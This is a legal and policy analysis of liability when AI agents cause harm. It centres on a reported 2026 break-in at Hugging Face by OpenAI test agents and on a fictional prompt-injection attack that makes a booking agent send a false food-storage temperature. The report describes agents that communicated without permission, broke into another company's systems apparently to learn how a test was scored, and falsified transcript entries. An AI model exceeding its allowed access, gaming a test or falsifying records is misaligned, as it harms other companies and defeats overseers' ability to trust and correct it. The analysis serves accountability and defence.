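The best-documented reconstruction so far is of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's agents broke in during a cybersecurity test, not while exchanging tasks with a business partner's agents. But the two companies had separate records and still had to discover that they were investigating the same event.

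Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had entered part of its infrastructure. Hugging Face had removed the intruder, replaced credentials and informed the police, but it did not know which model was behind the attack. The next day, according to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

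A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials in an account on a third company's platform. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response, and had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI told Hugging Face of the link and disclosed its involvement publicly on 21 July. The shared credentials linked the two companies' findings, as a trace number would. Hugging Face's early disclosure probably helped too, since OpenAI knew from it which company to call.

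Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside server the agents had used, and matched them with its own. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the attack data, so it ran an open-weight model on its own machines. A company that expects to investigate attacks should have such a model ready.

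OpenAI also gave access to investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices. They could examine more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack.

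The transcripts at OpenAI were also the best evidence of the agents' motive. Hugging Face had inferred from its logs of the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning in the transcripts, concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored.

Much stayed uncertain even with this access:

- The transcripts gave no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated them and checked their method against twenty exact times from OpenAI.
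- They believed they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board, partly because system resets had erased some of it.
- At least 96 transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. All the cases they found were small tests, but better forgeries would have been harder to notice.
- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained powers that might have let them edit it. The investigators thought tampering unlikely but could not rule it out.
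- They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the material, although that model had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes, and they could not exclude that it had misled them.

OpenAI also chose the period and agreed the questions. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, so it is good evidence of what the agents did but provides little evidence of whether OpenAI took reasonable care.

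OpenAI's own timeline is more useful to a claimant on that question. In late May, a team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. After an alert on 27 June, on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. They took the service offline, but the tests resumed two days later. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of that response did not know how significant the agents' communication was. Information that one team had did not reach the people who could have stopped the tests.

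OpenAI's technical report concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further, since an earlier response would not necessarily have prevented the break-in. A careful admission can quickly be reported as a broader one. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was foreseeable. Still, if OpenAI had said nothing, Hugging Face and others would have lacked facts they needed. The Decoder reported that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers examine the most serious ones.

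### Reporting duties that can run at once

One incident can trigger several legal deadlines, and each company's deadline usually runs from when that company learned of the incident. The table lists the main rules in the European Union and the United States.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Does it cover an agent offered only online? | Who else needs a warning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Manufacturers of digital products | 24 hours, with details within 72 hours | Usually not | Affected users of the product |
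| NIS2 (EU) | Mostly medium-sized and large companies in listed sectors | 24 hours, with details within 72 hours | Yes, if the provider counts as a cloud or managed service | Customers, where appropriate |
| DORA (EU) | Banks and other financial companies | 4 hours after classing the incident as major, and within 24 hours of learning of it | Through the financial company that uses it | Clients whose finances are affected |
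| GDPR (EU) | Companies that decide how personal data is used | 72 hours | Yes | People at high risk; a company processing data for another must tell that company |
| AI Act (EU) | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days, or 2 to 10 for the gravest cases | Yes, if high-risk | No general duty to warn connected companies |
| SEC disclosure rule (US) | Companies listed in the US | 4 business days after finding the incident material | Yes | Nobody individually, but the filing is public |
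| Bank incident rule (US) | Banks | 36 hours | Yes, if a bank depends on it | Service providers must warn affected banks |
| State data breach laws (US) | Businesses holding residents' data | Varies; 30 days in California | Yes | Affected residents and the data's owner |

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must report weaknesses that attackers are actively exploiting, arguably including a weakness to prompt injection, as well as severe security incidents. A manufacturer that fails to report risks a fine of up to €15m or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover. The Act applies if the carrier's vendor sells the booking agent as software to install, and it also covers any online service the software needs to work. If customers reach the agent only through a website, it is normally a service outside the Act.

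NIS2 may then apply to the vendor as a cloud provider, but the companies using the agents can easily fall outside it. Its road transport category covers traffic authorities and operators of intelligent transport systems, not ordinary hauliers. Its food category covers wholesale distribution and industrial production, so it excludes a grocer that only runs shops. If all the companies in the fictional case were in Europe, the vendor might be the only one required to report the security incident, and it would have no clear duty to warn the warehouse, which isn't its customer.

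The other European rules would do little to help the warehouse. GDPR applies only if the attack exposed personal data, and DORA applies only to the financial sector. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents depends on its high-risk rules, which have been postponed and would probably not cover a booking agent. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, but The Next Web notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in.

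In the United States, the grocer's $2.4m loss would probably be too small for a large listed company to disclose. A 2022 federal law, CIRCIA, requires critical infrastructure companies to report major incidents within 72 hours, but this duty starts only when the law's final rule takes effect. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain critical safety incidents within 15 days. Its law is aimed at catastrophic risks, so a false bank account number would not qualify.

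The spoiled food may trigger a stricter duty than the compromised agent. Under US law, a registered food warehouse must tell the Food and Drug Administration within 24 hours if it finds that food it held is reasonably likely to cause serious harm to health. The agency can then require the warehouse to notify the company that supplied the food and the companies that received it. EU law requires food businesses to be able to identify their direct suppliers and business customers. No general rule imposes similar duties on companies whose agents exchange instructions, so a company that wants a prompt warning has to rely on a notice clause in its contract.

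Companies sometimes delay a report because they fear it will count as an admission. Under NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act, reporting alone doesn't increase a company's liability. A claimant may still try to use the contents against the company, so all its reports on an incident should give the same times and facts. A carrier that tells one authority it learned of the attack on Monday and another that it learned on Wednesday will have to explain the difference in court.

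### NIST's guidance on agent incidents

The current version of SP 800-61, NIST's general guide to incident response, dates from 2025 and advises organisations on preparing for, detecting and recovering from cybersecurity incidents. In May 2026, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) described how AI might be involved in an incident, for example as the victim or as a tool for deceiving people. NIST planned to begin with two workstreams, one of them on updating response practices for attacks on AI systems.

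Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that existing definitions of an incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm, according to Technology Policy Institute (2026). US federal law defines an incident mainly by a lack of lawful authority or a breach of security rules. The warehouse's security team could therefore decide that the grocer's storage instruction wasn't an incident, because it was sent with genuine credentials.

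By December 2026, the debate had shifted to how NIST's guidance helps the companies that are harmed. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that NIST's playbook leaves victims "dangerously exposed". NIST can't require the carrier to share its logs with the warehouse, but Reid and colleagues recommend that companies in a shared environment agree on a joint response plan before an incident. The carrier, the grocer and the warehouse could use such a plan to name the people to call at night and the expert who receives the logs, and could rehearse it once a year with a harmless false instruction.

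## Claims between companies that have no contract

The warehouse in the fictional case has no contract with the carrier or either vendor. To recover its losses from them, it has to rely on tort law, which covers wrongs other than breach of contract. Legal experts consulted for the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect lawsuits over AI agents' break-ins to rest mostly on negligence, which is also the warehouse's best claim.

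### Whose act it was

An employer is liable for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer hired, trained and supervised the employee carefully. If this rule covered AI agents, the warehouse would only have to show that the booking agent did something wrong, not that anyone at the carrier was careless.

The rule that employers are liable for their employees' wrongs doesn't transfer easily to software. The Restatement (Third) of Agency treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it, because only a person can be an agent in the legal sense. The employer's liability also depends on a wrong by the employee, and a program has no legal duties to breach. Some scholars would apply the rule by analogy, arguing that a company that saves wages by using an AI agent should also bear the cost of the agent's mistakes. A court that agreed would still have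 to decide what counts as a mistake by a language model.

Agency law can even help the carrier. If its vendor runs the booking agent as a service, the carrier can argue that the vendor is an independent contractor, and a company usually isn't liable for its contractor's carelessness. The warehouse would then have to show that the carrier itself was careless, perhaps in choosing the vendor or in deciding what the agent could access.

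However, a company can't avoid liability by treating its software as a separate party. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot said travellers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, but the airline's policy ruled out claims after the trip. Air Canada argued, as the tribunal understood it, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

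The warehouse can cite *Moffatt* against any defendant that blames its agent, but the case gives it little other help. The tribunal held Air Canada liable because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so liability still depended on carelessness. Moffatt was also a paying customer, not a third party two companies removed from the defendant. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts.

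California's AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, puts the same point into statute. It bars the carrier, the grocer and both vendors from blaming an AI system's autonomy for the harm. But the law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow. The statute creates no new claim, and defendants can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. They can also argue that others share responsibility, as the Independent Tribune points out.

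AB 316 therefore does little in a case with an attacker. The carrier would argue that a criminal made its agent send the false temperature, not that the agent decided to send it. That is an argument about causation. The statute matters more when no criminal is involved, for example if the grocer's agent had misread a delivery note.

Its wording also restricts only defendants, so if the carrier accused the warehouse of carelessness, the warehouse could still reply that its storage agent had raised the temperature autonomously. A court would probably give that argument little weight, since the warehouse chose the agent and set its limits.

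Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), took a similar position at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. He said that if "someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody would ask what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Ferguson saw no need for new laws yet and added that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan infers that companies will need logs showing who authorised a task, what the agent was permitted to do and which limits applied.

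Ferguson's comparison fits a company whose agent carries out the company's own task badly. It fits the carrier less well, because the attacker told the booking agent to send false instructions. Ferguson has also been more sympathetic to companies that only make tools. In 2024, as a commissioner, Ferguson dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, a company whose writing tool could generate fake reviews, and the FTC dropped the order the following year. In any case, the FTC Act doesn't let private companies sue, so the warehouse could cite Ferguson's view but not base a claim on it.

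### A duty to a stranger

Since the employer's rule probably doesn't apply, the warehouse has to prove that each company it sues was itself negligent. It must first show that the company owed it a duty of care. For physical harm, most US states start from the rule that anyone whose conduct creates a risk of injury or property damage must take reasonable care, even towards strangers. In California, everyone is responsible for injuries caused by a lack of "ordinary care" in managing their property, according to the Legislature's analysis of AB 316.

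The carrier would object that it did nothing to the warehouse and only failed to keep a criminal out of its system. The law seldom requires a company to protect strangers from criminals. But an agent that the carrier had connected to its customers sent the false temperature from the carrier's own server. That looks more like creating a danger than failing to prevent one, so the warehouse seems to have the better argument.

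The carrier might also object that it would owe a duty to every company that any customer's agent contacts. This objection is stronger for the provider of a general-purpose assistant than for a carrier of chilled food. A false storage temperature endangers only those who own, store or eat the food, and the carrier knows that these people exist, even if it doesn't know their names.

The vendors are harder to hold liable because they were only carrying out contracts with somebody else. New York's highest court considered a similar defendant in *Espinal v. Melville Snow Contractors* (2002), after a worker slipped in a parking lot that a contractor had ploughed. It held that a contractor normally owes no duty to outsiders, but does owe one if its careless work creates or increases a danger, if the outsider relied on it to keep performing the work, or if it has completely taken over its customer's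 responsibility for safety.

Under that test, the carrier's vendor could well be liable if one of its updates had removed the barrier between outside documents and outgoing messages. If the vendor had only failed to add a filter, it would have a good defence in New York. The warehouse would have a better chance of winning in a state that applies the broad rule to vendors too.

The grocer's duty is the easiest to establish because its agent directly told the warehouse to store food at 12°C, and the grocer knew who would act on the message. The grocer may still argue that only its contract with the warehouse determines what it owes.

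### Reasonable care for a sender and a receiver

The next element is breach, meaning that the company took less care than a reasonable company would have. US judges sometimes explain this with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless for omitting a precaution if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Since few precautions eliminate the risk, it is more exact to define P as the amount by which the precaution would reduce the probability of harm.

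Suppose the carrier could spend $30,000 a year to separate the software that reads outside documents from the agent that writes to customers, and that this would cut the yearly chance of the fictional attack from 2% to 0.5%. The grocer, the warehouse and the shopper together lose $3.32m in the attack. If the court counts all of their losses, the precaution saves 1.5% of that sum, or about $50,000 a year, and the carrier was careless to omit it. If the chance fell only from 0.5% to 0.1%, the precaution would save about $13,000 a year, and the carrier could reasonably decline it.

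Nobody has reliable figures for these probabilities, so a court would rely on technical standards, published advice and expert witnesses. The carrier might point out that other carriers use the same setup, which would help its case but not decide it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios that would have warned them. The court reasoned that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a new device.

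What counts as reasonable care depends on a company's place in the chain. A sender such as the carrier controls what its agent can receive and send. A booking agent may need to state the temperature inside a truck, but it has no reason to tell a customer how to store food, so the carrier could have blocked all such messages. Once the carrier suspects an attack, reasonable care also includes disconnecting the agent and warning the carrier's partners.

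A receiver can't control any of that, but it can limit what an incoming message can change. The grocer could have ignored storage instructions from a carrier. The warehouse could have programmed its cold room to refuse any setting above 5°C for chilled food, no matter who sent it. The programming would take a technician a few hours, and under the formula, even a small chance of losing $0.4m of stock would justify it.

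| Defendant | What the warehouse would accuse it of | Its best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier | It let an agent that read outside documents send unchecked instructions | A criminal caused the harm, and the grocer chose to pass the instruction on |
| Grocer | Its agent took a storage temperature from a carrier and repeated it as the grocer's own | Its contract sets the limits of what it owes, and the warehouse should have refused 12°C |
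| Carrier's vendor | It gave the booking agent unsafe default permissions | It owed the warehouse no duty, or the carrier had changed the settings |
| Grocer's vendor | It built a purchasing agent that forwards instructions unrelated to its task | The grocer could have required an employee's approval |

The warehouse can't see any of these companies' internal records before it sues. In US courts, a claimant with a plausible complaint can then demand the other side's documents. German courts give claimants much less access to an opponent's files, so the warehouse gains a major advantage by suing in the United States.

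### Proving the cause

The warehouse also has to show that it would probably have avoided the harm if the defendant had been careful. The defendant need not be the only cause. If the carrier's agent had not sent the false temperature, or the grocer's agent had not forwarded it, the stock would have stayed cold, so each company's conduct is a cause.

It is harder to show that a missing precaution caused harm when the precaution works only some of the time. In tests by Li and colleagues, Nvidia's filter stopped most requests for internal resources but few hidden scripts. A company attacked through a request for internal resources could probably have stopped the attack by installing the filter. But if the attack came through a hidden script, the company could admit that it should have had a filter and still defeat the claim, because the filter would probably have failed.

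A claimant's lawyer should concentrate on precautions that don't rely on a model's judgment, such as a fixed temperature limit or a withheld permission, because these would have stopped the harm every time. If the argument depends on how a model would have behaved, experts may have to repeat the attack many times, because the same agent can follow the instructions in a document in one run and ignore them in the next.

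### Foreseeable harm and the attacker's crime

For a careless company to be liable, it must have been able to foresee the kind of harm, but not the exact sequence of events or the size of the loss. Bookings for refrigerated trucks routinely include temperatures, and food spoils when a temperature is wrong. With the published warnings about attacks between agents, this makes spoiled stock a fairly ordinary consequence, although the carrier would argue that it is too remote from booking software. The Independent Tribune adds that foreseeability will become easier to argue as break-ins by agents become more common.

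The carrier's best defence is probably that the attacker committed a crime. Courts sometimes treat a deliberate crime as a "superseding cause", which replaces the defendant's carelessness as the legal cause of the harm. They generally don't if the risk of that crime was the reason the defendant had to take care. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a federal appeals court held a landlord responsible for an assault on a tenant in a hallway. The landlord had let the building's security decline even though it knew of earlier crimes there.

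Pennsylvania's Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to hacking in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018). Hackers had stolen the personal data of about 62,000 employees from a hospital group and used some of it to file false tax returns. The employees alleged that the group had collected the data and stored it without adequate security. The court held that, if so, the hackers' crime did not release the group from its duty of care.

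A carrier that neglected to protect against prompt injection can hardly call an injection attack a superseding cause, because the protection exists only to stop such attacks. It would have a better defence if the attacker had used a new technique that no careful company could have known about, but then the carrier may not have been careless at all.

The grocer's conduct also came between the carrier's message and the spoiled stock, but ordinary carelessness at that stage doesn't usually free the company that made the original error from liability. If the grocer had discovered the false temperature at noon and said nothing until evening, however, the carrier could argue that the grocer alone was responsible for the food that spoiled in the afternoon.

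### Whether the receiver was also at fault

Every defendant would argue that the warehouse was partly to blame for its loss. It connected a cold room to software that follows instructions in outside text, despite public advice to distrust such text. The carrier had no part in that decision and could not have known how much control the warehouse would give to incoming messages.

The warehouse would reply that A2A gave it no way to inspect the sender. It saw only an instruction about the grocer's food, sent with the grocer's genuine login. If companies had to treat every such message as an attack, they would gain little from using agents, and senders would have less reason to secure their own agents.

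US courts have dealt with a similar conflict in email fraud, although the companies in those cases had contracts with each other. In *Arrow Truck Sales v. Top Quality Truck & Equipment* (2015), fraudsters sent false bank details to a truck buyer, who paid more than $500,000 into the wrong account. A federal court in Florida made the buyer bear the loss because the details differed from earlier ones and the buyer had not phoned to check them. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a hacker used the seller's email account to redirect about $736,000. A federal appeals court ruled that a trial was needed to decide whether the seller had secured its email carelessly and whether the buyer should have noticed something wrong.

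These cases suggest that courts will ask which company could more easily have caught the false instruction. A receiver that cannot inspect the sender has more reason to check the content carefully, and the warehouse could have recognised that 12°C was too warm for chilled food without knowing anything about the carrier. It would probably bear some of the blame. If the attacker had changed only a delivery date, no simple rule would have caught the error, and the warehouse would have a much better excuse.

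In most US states, the warehouse's own fault would reduce what it recovers. In a few, including Maryland and Virginia, even slight fault can defeat a negligence claim.

### Which losses the warehouse can recover

Under the economic loss rule, many US states restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, meaning loss without injury or property damage. Supporters argue that one careless act can disrupt thousands of businesses, and that businesses can protect themselves with contracts and insurance. Critics reply that a company can't make a contract with another company it has never heard of, and the warehouse is in that position.

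The $0.4m of spoiled stock is property damage, so the rule doesn't apply to it. Suppose that, of the $0.5m of lost business, the warehouse lost $0.2m because it could not fill orders from the spoiled stock, and $0.3m because it disconnected its agents from all its partners for a week. Courts often award lost profit that results from damage to the claimant's own property, such as the $0.2m. The $0.3m is harder to recover, because the warehouse would have lost it even if none of its stock had spoiled.

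The English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973) shows where this line falls. Contractors cut a power cable and stopped a steelworks. The owner recovered £368 for metal damaged in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that batch. It did not recover the £1,767 profit it would have made on four more batches if the power had stayed on.

German law reaches a similar result through section 823 of its Civil Code, which protects property but not wealth in general. In 1964, Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed a hatchery to claim for eggs ruined when a damaged cable cut power to its incubator, a loss much like that of the warehouse's food. German law allows claims for pure financial loss only in special cases, such as a breach of a statute meant to protect the claimant.

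US states differ mostly over the $0.3m:

- In New York, the warehouse would probably lose. In *532 Madison Avenue Gourmet Foods* (2001), the state's highest court rejected claims by shops that had to close after a building collapse but suffered no damage themselves.
- California follows the same general rule, and its Supreme Court applied it in 2019 to businesses that lost customers during a gas leak. It makes an exception for a "special relationship", which can exist if the defendant's transaction was meant to affect the claimant. The warehouse could argue that the truck was booked to carry food to or from its building.
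- New Jersey is more generous. In *People Express Airlines v. Consolidated Rail* (1985), it let an airline claim for business lost during an evacuation, because the airline belonged to an identifiable group that the defendant could expect to harm.
- Pennsylvania allows claims for financial loss if the defendant's duty exists independently of any contract, as the court also decided in *Dittman*.

If the warehouse proved everything else and was not at fault itself, it would recover about this much from the carrier:

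| Law | Spoiled stock ($0.4m) | Unfilled orders ($0.2m) | Week without connections ($0.3m) | Likely total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Yes | Probably | Probably not | $0.6m |
| California | Yes | Probably | Only with a special relationship | $0.6m to $0.9m |
| New Jersey | Yes | Probably | Possibly | $0.6m to $0.9m |
| England | Yes | Yes | No | $0.6m |
| Germany | Yes | Yes | Very unlikely | $0.6m |

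The grocer would do much worse if it sued the carrier's vendor, with which it has no contract. Its false payments, lost business and investigation costs are all purely financial losses, so in a state that strictly limits claims for such losses, it might recover none of its $2.4m. It is therefore much harder for a company to sue a stranger over an attack that causes only financial loss than over one that spoils food.

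A chain of contracts can weaken one company's claim against another, even if the two have no contract with each other. When hackers stole card data from the grocery chain Schnucks, banks that had to replace the cards sued it. In 2018, a federal appeals court rejected their claims under Illinois and Missouri law, partly because the banks and the grocer had all joined card networks with their own rules for such losses. In 2013, another appeals court had let card-issuing banks proceed against the payment processor Heartland under New Jersey law, since they might otherwise have had no remedy. A company that joins a framework agreement for agents should therefore check what compensation the agreement provides for lost business, because a court may refuse to award more.

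### Why computer-misuse law fits badly

The warehouse might try to avoid these obstacles by suing under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking. The CFAA is primarily a criminal statute, but companies can also sue over violations, and they don't have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care.

The Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026) sets out what a claimant must usually show. The defendant must have intentionally accessed a "protected" computer, without authorisation or by exceeding it, and obtained information as a result. Protected computers include those used in interstate commerce. The loss must be at least $5,000 within a year.

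The warehouse's claim against the carrier would fail on intent, since the carrier didn't mean to enter anyone's system. It would also be weak on authorisation, because the grocer's agent used a login that the warehouse had issued. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access only if they enter parts of a system that are closed to them, not if they use an open part for a bad purpose. If the warehouse allowed the grocer's login to change temperatures, entering a false one misused that access but didn't exceed it.

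Another part of the Act covers anyone who knowingly sends a command and by doing so intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. That could describe the attacker, but not a company whose agent the attacker tricked. The underlying problem, as Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, is that hacking law assumes a person intended the break-in. Several law firms cited by the Independent Tribune note that no court has decided how to determine intent when a program breaks in without a human telling it to.

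Even a successful claim would pay for little of the harm. The Act's definition of loss covers the cost of investigating and restoring a system and revenue lost when service is interrupted, but not spoiled food.

*Amazon v. Perplexity* is the first ruling by a federal appeals court on AI agents under the CFAA, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional agent that can shop for its user. The agent takes screenshots of the page on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the agent out of its store, and sued in November 2025. In March 2026, a lower court issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until a case is decided.

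On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order because Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers. The judges reasoned that the Act applies to people and companies, and that the agent is only a tool that helped the user enter Amazon's store. Perplexity's servers exchanged data with the user's computer and never contacted Amazon's directly. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the Act could make ordinary users accomplices to a crime.

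The ruling leaves much unsettled about agents that companies run. It helped Perplexity that it didn't contact the other company's systems directly, but a vendor that hosts a booking agent on its own servers does. Perplexity's agent also did what its user asked, unlike a hijacked agent. If courts attribute access to the person whose wishes an agent carries out, a hijacked agent's access may be the attacker's, and the carrier would be another victim. If they attribute it to the company that runs the agent, the carrier accessed the grocer's system, but without meaning any harm.

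The judges did not decide whether a company that controls an agent more closely could be liable under the Act. They also said they were not deciding whether Perplexity could avoid liability in tort. A defendant therefore can't use the ruling to defeat a negligence claim.

California's computer-access law also covers anyone who knowingly causes unauthorised access. The Ninth Circuit thought Amazon would probably lose under it for the same reason. On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under that law over the Hugging Face break-in. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the group wants an order keeping OpenAI's agents out of other companies' systems and is not seeking damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

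Congress could close the gap by statute. At a hearing the next day, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a rule for AI developers: "if you break it, you pay for it." Hawley was preparing a bill to make technology companies liable for attacks by their agents, which put him at odds with the White House and much of the Republican Party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). The White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules, although experts doubt that existing law covers such agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). A rule like Hawley's would suit cases in which a developer's own agent breaks into a company. But when an attacker, two deployers and two vendors all played a part in the harm to the warehouse's stock, a court would still have to decide who was responsible.

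### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* targets OpenAI's own decisions and avoids the question of an agent's intent. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, which made the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards during tests, missed signs that agents had escaped, and told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

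The complaint has two legal grounds. The first is California's unfair competition law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI misled the public about its safety measures. The second is public nuisance, which covers conduct that interferes with the rights of a whole community. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, impose civil penalties and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices in question. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to its published technical reports and the safeguards it had strengthened.

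Courts disagree about how far public nuisance extends beyond its traditional uses, such as blocked roads and polluted rivers. In 2017, a California appeals court applied it to companies that had promoted lead paint for homes despite knowing it was dangerous. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply it to a maker of opioid painkillers. California is therefore a comparatively favourable state for Bonta, but an attack on one company is a less obvious injury to the public than lead in thousands of homes. The complaint tries to address this by arguing that any computer connected to the internet could be next.

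The warehouse could not simply bring the same claims as the state. Private companies can't collect ordinary damages under the unfair competition law, and they can sue over a public nuisance only if they suffered a special injury that the general public did not. A hijacked booking agent would also rarely endanger a whole community. The state's evidence could still be useful to other claimants, because internal records of ignored alerts would help show what an AI company knew and when.

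The case has only just begun. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), published a week after the filing, reports Bonta's reasons for suing but no ruling on either ground. Hugging Face could have brought the first major negligence claim over an AI agent's attack on another company, but its chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said he has no plans to sue.

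## What courts and regulators did when failures spread through software suppliers

No court has decided who pays when one company's AI agent harms another company through that company's own agent. But for more than a decade, courts have dealt with failures that spread from a software supplier to its customers, and lawyers in an agent case would probably argue from those cases.

Few of these disputes reached a final judgment. A defendant in a US court usually begins by asking the judge to dismiss the claim. The judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim, so this early ruling shows which arguments a claimant can bring but not who was at fault. If the claim survives, many defendants settle before trial, and a settlement sets no precedent.

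### The Salesloft Drift breach

Drift was an AI chat product that answered visitors to companies' websites and passed on sales leads. Companies often connected it to their accounts at Salesforce, which stores customer records for many businesses. They did this by giving Drift an OAuth token, a credential that let it access the account. Drift's owner, Salesloft, kept these tokens in its own cloud systems. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) points out that most customers probably saw Drift as just another approved app, although the safety of their data now depended on the security of Salesloft's cloud.

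From March to June 2025, an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site for storing code, according to The Record's *Salesloft hacker broke into GitHub*. The intruder spent months studying the company's systems, then reached Drift's cloud environment and stole the tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the intruder used them between 8 and 18 August to count the records in customers' Salesforce accounts, export large amounts of data and search it for passwords and keys to other services. The intruder also deleted the query jobs, but the logs survived.

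Salesloft warned customers on 19 August, and the next day it and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens. A week later, Google's investigators found that the thieves had also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts connected to Drift. The investigators told customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised.

CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* reports that a Google analyst put the number of potentially affected organisations at more than 700. Salesforce spoke of "a small number of customers" and said its own platform had no flaw. There seems to be no public estimate of the total loss. Bloomberg Law's *Salesforce Tells Clients It Won’t Pay Hackers for Extortion* (2025) reports that a hacking group threatened in October to publish stolen data, and that Salesforce told customers it would not pay a ransom.

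The victims included the security companies Zscaler, Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *At least 700 organizations potentially impacted by hack of Atlanta tech firm* (2025). If they missed the risk, a court might hesitate to blame an ordinary customer for missing it. But Okta, which sells login software, reported that the thieves had tried a stolen token on its account and failed, because the account accepted connections only from approved internet addresses. Salesloft could cite Okta against customers that had set no such limit. Cloudflare found 104 of its access tokens in the stolen records, so what a customer stored in its account also affected how much harm the theft could do.

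### Who has sued over Drift

In October 2025, people whose data was stolen filed the lawsuit most clearly about Drift, a proposed class action in a federal court in Georgia. They are suing Salesloft and AppFolio, a software company that serves the real estate industry. Caulder (2025), in *Salesloft, AppFolio Face Class Action Over Data Breach*, reports that the suit concerns more than 72,000 people who had dealt with AppFolio's customers. These people are several steps removed from Salesloft, much as the shopper in the fictional case is from the carrier. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether Salesloft owed them a duty of care.

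A separate, larger group of lawsuits against Salesforce arose from other attacks in 2025, in which criminals tricked employees of Salesforce's customers, often by phone, into giving them access. Some claimants asked for a single judge to handle 41 lawsuits over these thefts. In December 2025, the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order and Order Denying Transfer* (2025) refused, because each customer had suffered its own attack through its own employees. The panel did combine the lawsuits against the credit bureau TransUnion, since they all arose from one breach.

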